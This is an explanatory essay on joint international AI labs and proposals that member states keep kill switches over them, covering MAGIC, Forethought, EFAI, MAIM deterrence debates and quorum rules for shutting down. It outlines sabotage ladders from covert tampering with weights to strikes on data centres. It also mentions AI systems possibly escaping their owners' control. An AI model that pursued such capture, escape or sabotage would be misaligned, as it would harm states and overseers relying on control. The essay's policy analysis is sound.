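# Members' power to disable a joint AI lab as the last safeguard of its governance

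## What a joint AI lab is, and why members might keep the power to stop it

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several states own and govern to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Researchers have proposed such labs since at least 2023 as an alternative to a race between companies or between governments. A treaty or charter would set out what the lab may build and who decides. Because a charter works only if the parties obey it, some authors want the member states to be able to disable the lab's data centres as a last resort. The idea is closely related to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 account of how rival states might sabotage each other's AI projects. In a joint lab, however, the states would be threatening a project they own together.

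### Who would own, host and run the lab

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised plan. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) A treaty would make one highly secure facility the only place in the world where anyone may train advanced AI. Signatories would ban all other training runs above a set size (the paper suggests 10^24 arithmetic operations) and require cloud-computing companies to block them. The United States and China could champion the project, membership would be open to all other states, and the facility would be on neutral ground such as Singapore. All members would share the benefits, though fewer might take part in the most sensitive research. The paper sets out no voting rule, and it expressly leaves aside political feasibility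 and the detailed rules for enforcing the ban.

A looser model takes its name from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states jointly fund and manage its instruments. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a "CERN for AI" that pools the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. The partners would first build secure chips and data centres, then work out how to make very capable systems safe, and only then scale them up and distribute the results. He leaves open constitutional questions such as how many countries would take part, how they would make decisions, and whether the project would be a government agency or a government-funded non-profit.

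*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, gives definite answers to those questions. Its author expects to be wrong about the specifics but includes them so that others have something to criticise. The lab would be modelled on Intelsat, which states founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Its nine founding states would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries with essential roles in making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). One or more existing AI companies would do the development under contract. Half of the lab's compute, meaning its specialised chips and the data centres around them, would be in the United States and half in other founding states.

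Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and 10% would go to states that refrain from training their own frontier models. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies among them would get no vote. Ordinary business would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide it alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI system), would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

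The second condition, the consent of six founders, could become the only formal check on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds mark by itself. But the draft treaty in the note's appendix mentions only the share of votes.

Other proposals have different members. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) outlines a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a lab without the United States or China, in which mid-sized economies pool their computing, researchers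 and data to avoid depending on either country.

### What exists in late 2026

The nearest thing to a joint AI lab at the end of 2026 is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, but it has not yet opened. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), puts first-phase resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year.

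The states would own the lab indirectly. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, they are preparing a public consortium that would hold their computing capacity and be the shareholder of a non-profit European company. The company would hire the researchers, choose the projects and share out the machines. Neither body exists yet, and the organisers plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

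Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a joint lab for frontier models, which would bring it within the definition used here. The public contribution to EFAI, a hundred million processor hours a year, equals the output of about 11,400 chips running day and night. That is roughly 1% of American capacity in October 2025, which Abecassis and colleagues put at the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the share depends on which chips the states provide. The founders also say they want open science, but they have yet to fix the terms for publishing the lab's models. A lab of this size that gives away much of its work would offer little to anyone who seized it. The case for a power to disable concerns a much larger lab that leads the world.

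### How a charter could fail

Several of the plans aim, with good reason, to put the joint lab far ahead of any other. Brundage wants one project to be so far ahead that it can take its time over safety, and smaller projects could not overtake it even if they ignored safety. Forethought would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and Hausenloy and colleagues would make competing runs illegal. But a lead large enough to let the lab slow down may also be a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in capability large enough for the lab to impose its will on everyone else.

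Nobody knows whether AI can give anyone such a lead. The worry is most serious if AI systems speed up AI research itself, a process that Forethought and others call an intelligence explosion. Forethought gives the example of algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If AI turns out to be important only in the way that electricity or the internet was, a struggle over the lab would be a dispute about a very valuable enterprise, and the ordinary remedies might well be enough.

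But if the lead does become decisive, it matters who actually controls the lab, whatever its charter says. Capture means that one member, a group of members or the lab's own management takes control against the rules. The host state, the member on whose territory the facilities stand, is the obvious candidate because its police and soldiers are already there. MAGIC's design reduces this danger by using a neutral host such as Singapore, which would find it hard to defy the United States and China. But the design also puts everything in one building, so anyone who seized it, including the lab's managers, would control the whole lab.

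A government that breaks an ordinary treaty still needs other countries for markets, credit, spare parts and allies, which is a large part of why treaties last. Whoever captured a joint AI lab and held a decisive advantage would have little need of anyone, and so could carry on after losing a vote or a court case.

The losers also could not appeal to anyone stronger. A national court can send bailiffs, and in the end the police, to enforce its rulings, but no such force exists between states. When the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in 1986 over its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, the United States used its veto in the UN Security Council to block a resolution calling on it to comply. The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy already had to address this gap. A decisive advantage would widen it by removing the slower pressures that sometimes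 lead a powerful state to comply.

One of the worst cases Brundage lists for his project is that someone takes it over, "and thereby possibly even the world". He would guard against this mainly through security and openness, so that nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. This would make a secret theft much harder. It would do less against a government that acts openly, because the other members would see what was happening but would still need a way to stop it.

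### Leaving, vetoing and disabling

A member can leave the lab, taking its money, staff and goodwill, and perhaps the facilities on its own soil. If the member is part of the chip supply chain, leaving is a serious threat while the lab is growing. Forethought lists refusing to supply chips, or the machines that make them, among the ways other countries could bring the United States into a joint project. But leaving only cuts off future deliveries and doesn't disable the chips already installed.

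A veto works earlier, by blocking the decision itself. Under Forethought's rules, any four of the nine founders could block the release of a model's weights, since the other five would fall short of two thirds. The block holds only as long as the people who run the machines respect it, so a veto suits disputes among members who all intend to follow the charter.

Disablement is any act that stops the lab from working, whether through a switch the members agreed on or through sabotage outside the agreed procedures. It targets the chips, the power supply or the weights, so it can work even if whoever has seized the lab ignores the rules. Forethought's plan would give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. The stated purpose is to guard against the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. If the technology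 allows, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Hausenloy and colleagues also call for ways to abort a training run, but in case a model shows dangerous abilities, not in case a member breaks the treaty.

Suppose a lab has nine members, is laid out as Forethought suggests, and has a new model that can do most AI research unaided. One weekend the host state sends soldiers into the data centres on its territory, takes command of the staff and begins to train a successor model that will be loyal to its government. The other eight members validly veto the training run, but the host ignores them and continues. They then leave, taking their money, half of the compute and next year's chips. The host keeps the other half of the compute, which is already installed, and a model that may improve itself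 before the shortage of new chips has much effect. If the members had kept a working off switch for the chips in the host's data centres, they could have stopped the run that same weekend.

This depends heavily on the switch still working. The host may have found the switch and disconnected it, or copied the weights to machines that the switch does not reach. Disablement might succeed where the other two powers fail, but how often it would depends on engineering that the proposals leave mostly unspecified.

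### Denial and punishment

Members who hold such a power would hope never to use it. Its main value is in deterring anyone who might try to capture the lab. Around 1960, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial convinces an opponent that the act will fail, as a strong fortress does. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens harm that would outweigh the gain.

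Sanctions against a captor would be punishment, but if the capture succeeds and the lead is decisive, the states that threatened sanctions may no longer be able to impose them. An off-switch works mainly by denial, because the captor cannot run the data centres it has seized. It also punishes the captor, which loses its share of a very expensive investment. The members who press the switch lose their shares too, so a captor may doubt that they will go through with it.

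The best-known case of deterrence by punishment is mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union in the later Cold War. Each side had enough warheads in submarines and hardened silos to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Although neither could stop the other's missiles, neither could gain by firing first. Deterrence depended on weapons surviving the first strike, each side knowing who had attacked it, and the belief that a country already in ruins would still retaliate. Carrying out a threat to switch off a data centre takes much less resolve because it would not destroy cities. The threat is therefore easier to believe, but a member might also carry it out too readily.

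A switch works the same way whether the member using it has seen a real capture of the lab, has mistaken an ordinary dispute for one, or wants a larger share of the profits. The harm from a wrongful stop depends on whether anyone outside the lab can keep training frontier models. Under MAGIC's global ban, nobody else could lawfully do so, and the lab would lose mainly money and time. Forethought's lab might face competition from China, if China had declined to join, and every idle month would help a rival catch up. States considering such a lab would therefore have to judge whether a power to disable it would make capture unrewarding enough for them to build it together safely, or would let the most nervous member stop the lab without good reason.

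## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction between rival states

The idea of deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. The paper is about rival states with separate projects, above all the United States and China, not a lab with several owners. It predicts that such states will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the others through AI. Since every state can foresee this, the threat of sabotage may deter them all from seeking dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and an attack on an AI project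 a maiming attack.

### Why a state would sabotage a rival's project

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that built such a system and kept control of it would in effect have an enormous staff of superhuman scientists and engineers, whom it could set to work on weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they think any particular weapon matters less than how quickly the leader could invent and field the next one. Such a state might even escape nuclear deterrence, if it could stop its rivals' missiles. If the state lost control of the system instead, the system might pursue goals of its own and endanger other countries too. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they do not know whether its builder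 would keep control.

Promises of good behaviour would do little to change this. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, because nobody could hold the United States to its word once it had the system. Members of a joint lab would have the same reason to distrust promises from anyone who captured it.

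All this assumes that the leader gets far ahead, and a few months' advantage in ordinary AI development might not be enough for that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than assisting people. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion and turn a small lead into a very large one before anyone caught up. A state would also be most likely to lose control at this stage, because people would be supervising very little of the work.

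In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a large lead would appear. They note that from 2022 to 2025 Chinese AI was only about six months behind American AI. A country that fell behind could steal the leader's model weights, and nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would break the pattern of small leads. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has yet reported a fully autonomous recursion, let alone measured its speed.

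The next step in the argument is that sabotage would be feasible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI labs as lax, and the supply chains for the best chips as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs for the race.

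A government that expects its rivals to disable a project before completion has less reason to start it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this can restrain states without a treaty, as long as governments recognise the situation they are in. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same argument for general readers and predicts that MAIM will become the default as governments become aware of the possibility.

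The paper does not always make clear whether it is forecasting this or recommending it. Wildeford and Delaney criticize it for that, and an anonymous commenter who defends the paper beneath their essay concedes that it could have been clearer. According to the commenter, the paper forecasts that large AI projects are easy to watch and cripple, and that states will have reason to cripple some of them. It recommends, the commenter says, that states keep the projects easy to watch and cripple, even if technical progress would otherwise make them easier to hide or protect.

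### The escalation ladder and its upkeep

The paper arranges a state's options for sabotage in an escalation ladder. At the bottom is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and where it is vulnerable. Next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders might tamper with the training data, the model weights or the chip factories so that the finished model performs badly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. After that come open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then physical strikes on the data centre itself, which the paper suggests would probably be unnecessary. At the top, a state threatens targets unrelated to AI, and the dispute becomes a general conflict.

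The lower steps let a state object without starting a war. If a rival ignores a warning and then suffers a minor disruption, it learns that the objection was serious and that worse could follow. This helps only if both sides understand the ladder in roughly the same way, which is why much of the paper's practical advice is about maintaining the ladder.

Part of maintaining deterrence is telling rivals which projects would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a threshold and reject "AGI" as too vague. They do not think the threshold has to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with a loose threshold and refine it in talks as the technology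 changes.

States would also build their largest data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos, so that even a missile strike would kill few people. Inspections would help them tell a data centre running consumer services from one carrying out a recursion. Without inspections, a government would have to rely on its spies when deciding whether to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections, and argue that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept such measures.

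*Superintelligence Strategy* advises states not to harden their data centres against attack. It draws on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A country with good missile defences might have hoped to attack first and survive retaliation, so each side had an interest in the other remaining vulnerable. Similarly, a state that buried its data centres could attempt a recursion behind that protection, and its rivals might decide to attack before construction was finished.

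Under this regime, a project would have to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups while letting rival governments see its progress and disrupt it. Barnett and Scher (2025) make this point in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which examines a similar scenario under the name Threat of Sabotage. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to frontier AI.) Security that stops only the less capable intruders is hard to design, particularly when those intruders improve. Barnett and Scher also ask whether states might ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, which would be a closer counterpart to the 1972 treaty than an informal understanding.

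### Preventing an attack or answering one

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a state retaliates after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state instead sabotages a rival's project before the rival has attacked anyone, because it fears what the project will produce. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In Snyder's terms, MAIM is largely deterrence by denial, since the developer expects to end up without a superintelligence, though the higher steps of the ladder add some punishment.

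Wildeford and Delaney test MAIM against seven features that they think made MAD work, and find that AI lacks most of them. AI improves gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch to mark the point at which a rival should act. A state can see missiles coming and knows who sent them, but it may miss a hidden training run or be unable to trace a cyberattack. Nuclear forces can survive a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Nobody knows whether a state could strike back after an attack by advanced AI, or whether sabotage would work at all, since the owner might rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere. An AI system might also escape its owner's control, while warheads stay inert until someone launches them. Governments understand the logic of MAD, but few have yet accepted that of MAIM.

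Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these tests apply to a different kind of deterrence. MAIM does not need a force that survives a first strike, because the saboteur does not wait to be attacked before acting. It also does not need attribution, because sabotage can ruin a training run even if the developer cannot identify the culprit, and the developer will still take that risk into account.

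This seems right about retaliation but only half convincing about attribution, because the escalation ladder is supposed to communicate as well as disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state can use an early act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But the victim of an anonymous attack does not learn who objects or what would satisfy them. If a training run produces a poor model and the engineers cannot work out why, they may conclude that they made a mistake and try again. A government can delay a project covertly, but to warn its rival it will usually have to reveal something about its own role.

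Revealing that role may provoke the rival to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney say the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They imagine Chinese leaders preferring the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this vague American threat as proof that deterrence can work without exact thresholds, but it could also deter China from sabotaging an American project.

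Much then depends on whether governments believe that a rival's AI could dominate them. Wildeford and Delaney note that people now regard training a model as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, and a government would need great confidence in an untested theory to strike anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes. They add that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rival AI projects, and military cyber units need little to prepare attacks on data centres. This is plausible for the lower steps of the ladder, but it applies less to a missile strike, which a head of government would have to order and defend in public.

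### Whether the threat outweighs the prize

Even a credible threat deters a developer only if being attacked would leave it worse off than holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, questioned in March 2025 whether MAIM meets this condition. Their commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argues that a state which halts its AI development ends up essentially as badly off as a victim of sabotage, because both lose the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote this passage, report a similar objection from David Abecassis of MIRI (not the lead author of the multinational blueprint), who thinks a maiming attack would not hurt a determined rival enough to keep it out of the race.

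In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. The numbers only rank the outcomes. The game also leaves out sabotage, which is easy to add if the numbers are treated as quantities.

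Suppose one state holds back and tries to sabotage a rival that races, succeeding with probability *p*. If a sabotaged racer still gets 3, the same as if it had held back, it can expect 4(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 4 − *p*. That is more than 3 unless sabotage is certain to work, so the rival does better by racing, which is the RAND objection. If sabotage leaves the racer with only 1, it can expect 4 − 3*p*, and racing becomes worse than holding back once sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time. Sabotage has to be more reliable when the prize is larger. If winning were worth 10, it would have to succeed about 78% of the time.

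The strength of the threat therefore depends on how much more a state loses by being sabotaged than by complying. Rehman and colleagues compare sabotage with giving up AI development. But if rivals object only to a recursion, a state can comply and keep its commercial and scientific AI, whereas an attack on its data centres might destroy those as well. A narrow prohibition strengthens the threat because a state gives up less by complying. It also makes violations harder to detect, because rivals have to tell a recursion from ordinary AI research in the same buildings.

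Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even if a determined state went ahead, because protecting its data centres would divert resources from research, and because it might choose safer methods if rivals had tied the worst threats to a recursion. If it refused inspections and built fortifications despite repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These benefits would be real but much less than deterrence, because a state that knows what its rival intends and has failed to dissuade it still has to decide whether to fight.

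Rehman and colleagues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that those who try to stop it are defending themselves. That may be fair when a state really is seeking dominance, but it doesn't help a state whose rivals have misread its intentions.

### Detecting a recursion in time

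Rivals can stop a recursion only if they notice it before it produces a superintelligence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, April 2025) that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so a threshold set at its beginning would leave no time to respond. They answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If those projections are wrong, inspections could support an earlier threshold with a wider margin. But an earlier threshold would also forbid more useful research, so states would give up more by complying, which weakens the answer to the RAND objection.

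Barnett and Scher's general condition is that rivals can detect and stop a dangerous project faster than its owner can break out, meaning advance in secret beyond the permitted level of AI. States could meet this condition by monitoring each other more closely, and Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed reconnaissance flights over their territory. States could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as the naval powers destroyed warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Dismantling hardware may not be enough once AI systems can automate AI research, because a state might then break out quickly with limited compute. States might also have to delete their most capable models, and it would be very hard to prove that no copies remained.

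Sabotage may also be hard to repeat, because each successful attack reveals a weakness to the victim. Barnett and Scher ask whether workable methods might eventually run out. A regime that has to last for years would need new methods of sabotage at least as fast as developers closed off the old ones.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. His essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and that later published the reply to the critics. Arnold argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to count, are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which American officials and many leading developers said they had not expected. DeepSeek had developed it at considerably lower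 cost than American frontier models, partly through better algorithms, which a satellite image of a data centre would not have revealed.

Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to track, and in many places at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, each with some of its work spread across different sites. Spying on all of them could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who checks a rival's progress can also steal what the rival has learned. Each side would have reason to hide its progress, and perhaps to spread false information that made it look further behind.

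These difficulties lead to two kinds of mistake. In one of Arnold's examples, China buys up advanced chips for a national cloud service and the United States, believing that China is close to superintelligence, sabotages it for nothing. In another, American agencies miss an important new model design and do not respond at all. If a government thinks that missing a real bid would cost it everything, it will tolerate many false alarms to avoid it. Its rival knows this and may decide to attack first. (A joint lab would have its own sources of false alarms, which need separate treatment.)

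Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Agreed thresholds and inspections would give it a less drastic option. This is a strong argument for inspections but a weaker one for preparing sabotage, because a government that has already planned attacks on data centres and come to see them as legitimate can attack more quickly in response to a false alarm.

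### Resilience as an alternative

Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed alternative strategies that rely partly on resilience. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that mutual restraint, assurance and resilience could replace threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, which they hope would also protect American technological progress from disruption.

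This contradicts the advice to leave data centres exposed, although both positions draw on the Cold War. The 1972 treaty kept cities vulnerable, so neither government could expect its people to survive a war it started. But both countries also protected their missiles, so neither had to fire hastily for fear of losing them. Under MAIM, a data centre is like the cities, because its exposure keeps its owner cautious. Supporters of resilience see it as more like the missiles, since leaving it exposed may tempt an enemy to strike early.

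The better comparison again depends on how large an advantage AI can give. If the leader gains only an ordinary advantage, resilient data centres reduce tension, because rivals can't win by attacking them and won't be ruined if they don't. But if a recursion can give its owner a decisive advantage, the same resilience helps the owner complete the recursion.

Game theory has not settled the matter either. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used it in *The Manhattan Trap*, which the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* discusses alongside MAIM. They concluded that a race to superintelligence would endanger international stability more than the nuclear arms race did, because it would make great-power war and loss of control over AI more likely and would undermine liberal democracy. This is a good reason to look for an alternative to racing, but threats of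 sabotage are only one option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put international cooperation first and add "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures".

Barnett and Scher are wary of relying on sabotage. Under a Threat of Sabotage regime, they rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium and the risk of war as high, as high as in a US government race for dominance. They rate both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgements and fit the policy that MIRI supports. But they also identify a problem that better inspections would not solve. The United States and China might convince each other that neither was seeking dominance and then both rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. Neither would have a motive to sabotage the other, and either might still lose control of the AI it built.

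### What the paper says about shared projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say little about joint development, and their remarks don't all support the same conclusion. They reject the monopoly strategy, in which one project tries to get decisively ahead of everyone else, and they discuss a "CERN for AI" as a variant of it. That classification makes sense for a lab that leaves out a major power. If Forethought's nine founders built a superintelligence without China, the Chinese government would have much the same reason to sabotage it as if the United States had built it alone. The classification fits MAGIC less well, because any state could join and the danger would come mainly from inside.

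The paper also mentions "joint off-switches" as a collective counterpart to sabotage by a single state. It ends with the hope that, in a calmer and richer period, states might proceed to a slow, "multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" with little tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. Its strategy would thus deter any one state from starting a recursion but could allow one later under joint supervision. The paper does not specify who would own the machines, how the supervisors would make decisions, or what the others could do if one supervisor took over. It does not propose MAIM as the charter of a joint lab, and its case for MAIM between rivals does not show that it would work among partners.

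Some of the reasoning does apply to a joint lab. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have good reason to worry if it began a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Members of a joint lab would have the same worry about a host state that started one against the rules. They also argue that wary states are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and block violations. A member's power to disable the lab could be part of such a mechanism.

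The closest thing to a built-in power of this kind is a question in the MIRI agenda. Barnett and Scher ask how countries could coordinate to set up the means of sabotage, and what the "palatable and viable version" of placing bombs under each other's data centres would be. They list this as a problem for future research and do not suggest a design.

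## Who may stop the lab: one member, a quorum or a joint switch

Most proposals that mention an off-switch for a joint AI lab give little detail on how many members would have to agree to use it. The fullest answer so far is in the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), which a single author put forward in 2026. It takes MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) devised for rival states, and builds it into an international institution of the kind that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in MAGIC. The published plan is a draft summary of a longer, unfinished report, and its author asked readers for objections.

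### An institution that holds the chips

The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would hold most of the world's frontier compute. It would start with today's large data centres and gradually merge them into one or a few sites. The author thinks the organisation could track advanced chips from the factory to an approved site and keep a reliable count, because so few companies can make them. Research using more than a set amount of compute would be legal only at those sites. The limit would fall over time, since better algorithms let researchers do more with fewer chips.

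Member states would run the organisation's models on the organisation's machines, for approved purposes. The organisation would monitor all exchanges between its AI systems and the outside world, partly to catch misuse and to prevent any member from keeping an important invention to itself. It would use advanced AI itself only for a short list of tasks, such as making AI safe and building defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Once the situation had settled, it would return much of the compute to states and become mainly a monitor.

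The model for the lab's government is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries began to pool two war industries in 1952. Like the Community's High Authority, the lab's executive could act quickly and with little interference from any one government. Members would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. A large enough minority of members could also pause AI development against the executive's wishes. The proposed parallel is the Community's Council of Ministers, which could constrain the High Authority on important decisions. It makes sense to give this power to members as well as the executive, because managers who have staked their careers on a project are poorly placed to judge when it should stop.

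### Penalties, a minority switch and missile strikes

The organisation would match its penalties to the severity of the violation. A member might use AI for a dangerous purpose that the filters missed, train models outside the approved sites or refuse an inspection. For a minor offence, the organisation would withhold its most advanced models. For a more serious one, it would withhold all its advanced models, and in the gravest cases it would also cut the member's general computing. Light penalties would need votes from only a small share of members, while heavy ones would need broad agreement. The organisation could enforce these penalties without violence because it runs the machines and can reduce a member's access.

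Such penalties suit an ordinary member that breaks the rules, but they are useless if someone has captured the organisation. They also don't affect chips that a defecting state has kept on its own territory. The proposal therefore gives states two further powers that do not depend on the organisation's cooperation.

One option is a remote off-switch for the data centres that a minority of members could operate. The author suggests about 30% as an illustration and accepts that the right figure might be higher, possibly above half. The threshold should be low enough that no coalition can protect a dangerous project by refusing to vote against it, but high enough that one state or a handful cannot abuse the switch. It should also give small states real power to intervene.

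The minority switch is meant to avoid the failures of existing arms-control treaties. After Syria violated the ban on chemical weapons, for instance, Russia vetoed action in the UN Security Council. With a minority switch, a large enough minority of members could disable the lab even if a great power refused to join them.

The other power is a military strike on the data centres, which any state with suitable weapons could carry out alone in an extreme case. As under MAIM, the sites would be far from cities. A strike needs neither a vote nor a working communication link to the chips, so it remains available even after the wrong people have taken control of the organisation. The author considers it the last check on the organisation itself.

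These thresholds are odd because the organisation would need broad agreement to cut one offender's computing, but three members out of ten could switch off the data centres. A minority that lost a vote on penalties could therefore turn to the more drastic measure. One reason to accept this is that a general stop also harms the members who order it, so they have less reason to order it for gain. A penalty harms only its target, so a majority might use it to push out a competitor. But this argument is weaker if the switch can single out one country's machines, or if some members depend on the lab much less than others.

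### One member, a minority or a majority

Suppose any *q* of a lab's *n* members can stop it by acting together. The lab then keeps running even if as many as *q* − 1 members try to stop it by mistake or out of malice, and it can still be stopped if as many as *n* − *q* members join in capturing it. These two limits always add up to *n* − 1, so raising *q* by one lets the lab withstand one more mistaken or malicious member but one fewer captor.

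In a lab with ten members, a rule that lets any one member stop the lab can in principle prevent a capture by the other nine, but one member's bad decision is enough to shut the lab down. Forethought's kill switches, which the leaders of all founding members would have access to, look like an example of this rule. The MSADS illustration, applied to a lab of ten, would require three members to agree. Two mistaken members then couldn't stop the lab, and three members still could if the other seven tried to capture it. If a majority of six is required, five mistaken members can't stop the lab, but five captors can prevent the rest from stopping it.

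A majority rule also gives the switch to the members who need it least. A majority can usually replace the managers or change the policy by voting, so it needs the switch only when the managers or a minority have stopped obeying votes. The member states most at risk from a capture are those that have just become outnumbered.

An invented example shows how large these effects might be. Each of the ten members has a 2% chance per year of wrongly concluding that someone has captured the lab. If a capture happens, each member outside the plot has an 80% chance of noticing it. Members make mistakes independently and act on what they believe. The table gives the yearly chance of a false shutdown and the chance that members stop a real capture, both when five members carry it out and when the host state does so alone.

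| Members needed to stop the lab | False shutdown in a year | Response if five members collude | Response if the host acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 33% | 98% |
| 6 | under 0.00001% | none | 91% |

Under the one-member rule, the lab would close by mistake about once every five and a half years. With thirty members, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would rise to 45% a year. Requiring three members would almost eliminate these mistakes and still stop a capture by half the membership 94% of the time. The majority rule would stop a host acting alone 91% of the time, but would be useless against a host with four or more accomplices.

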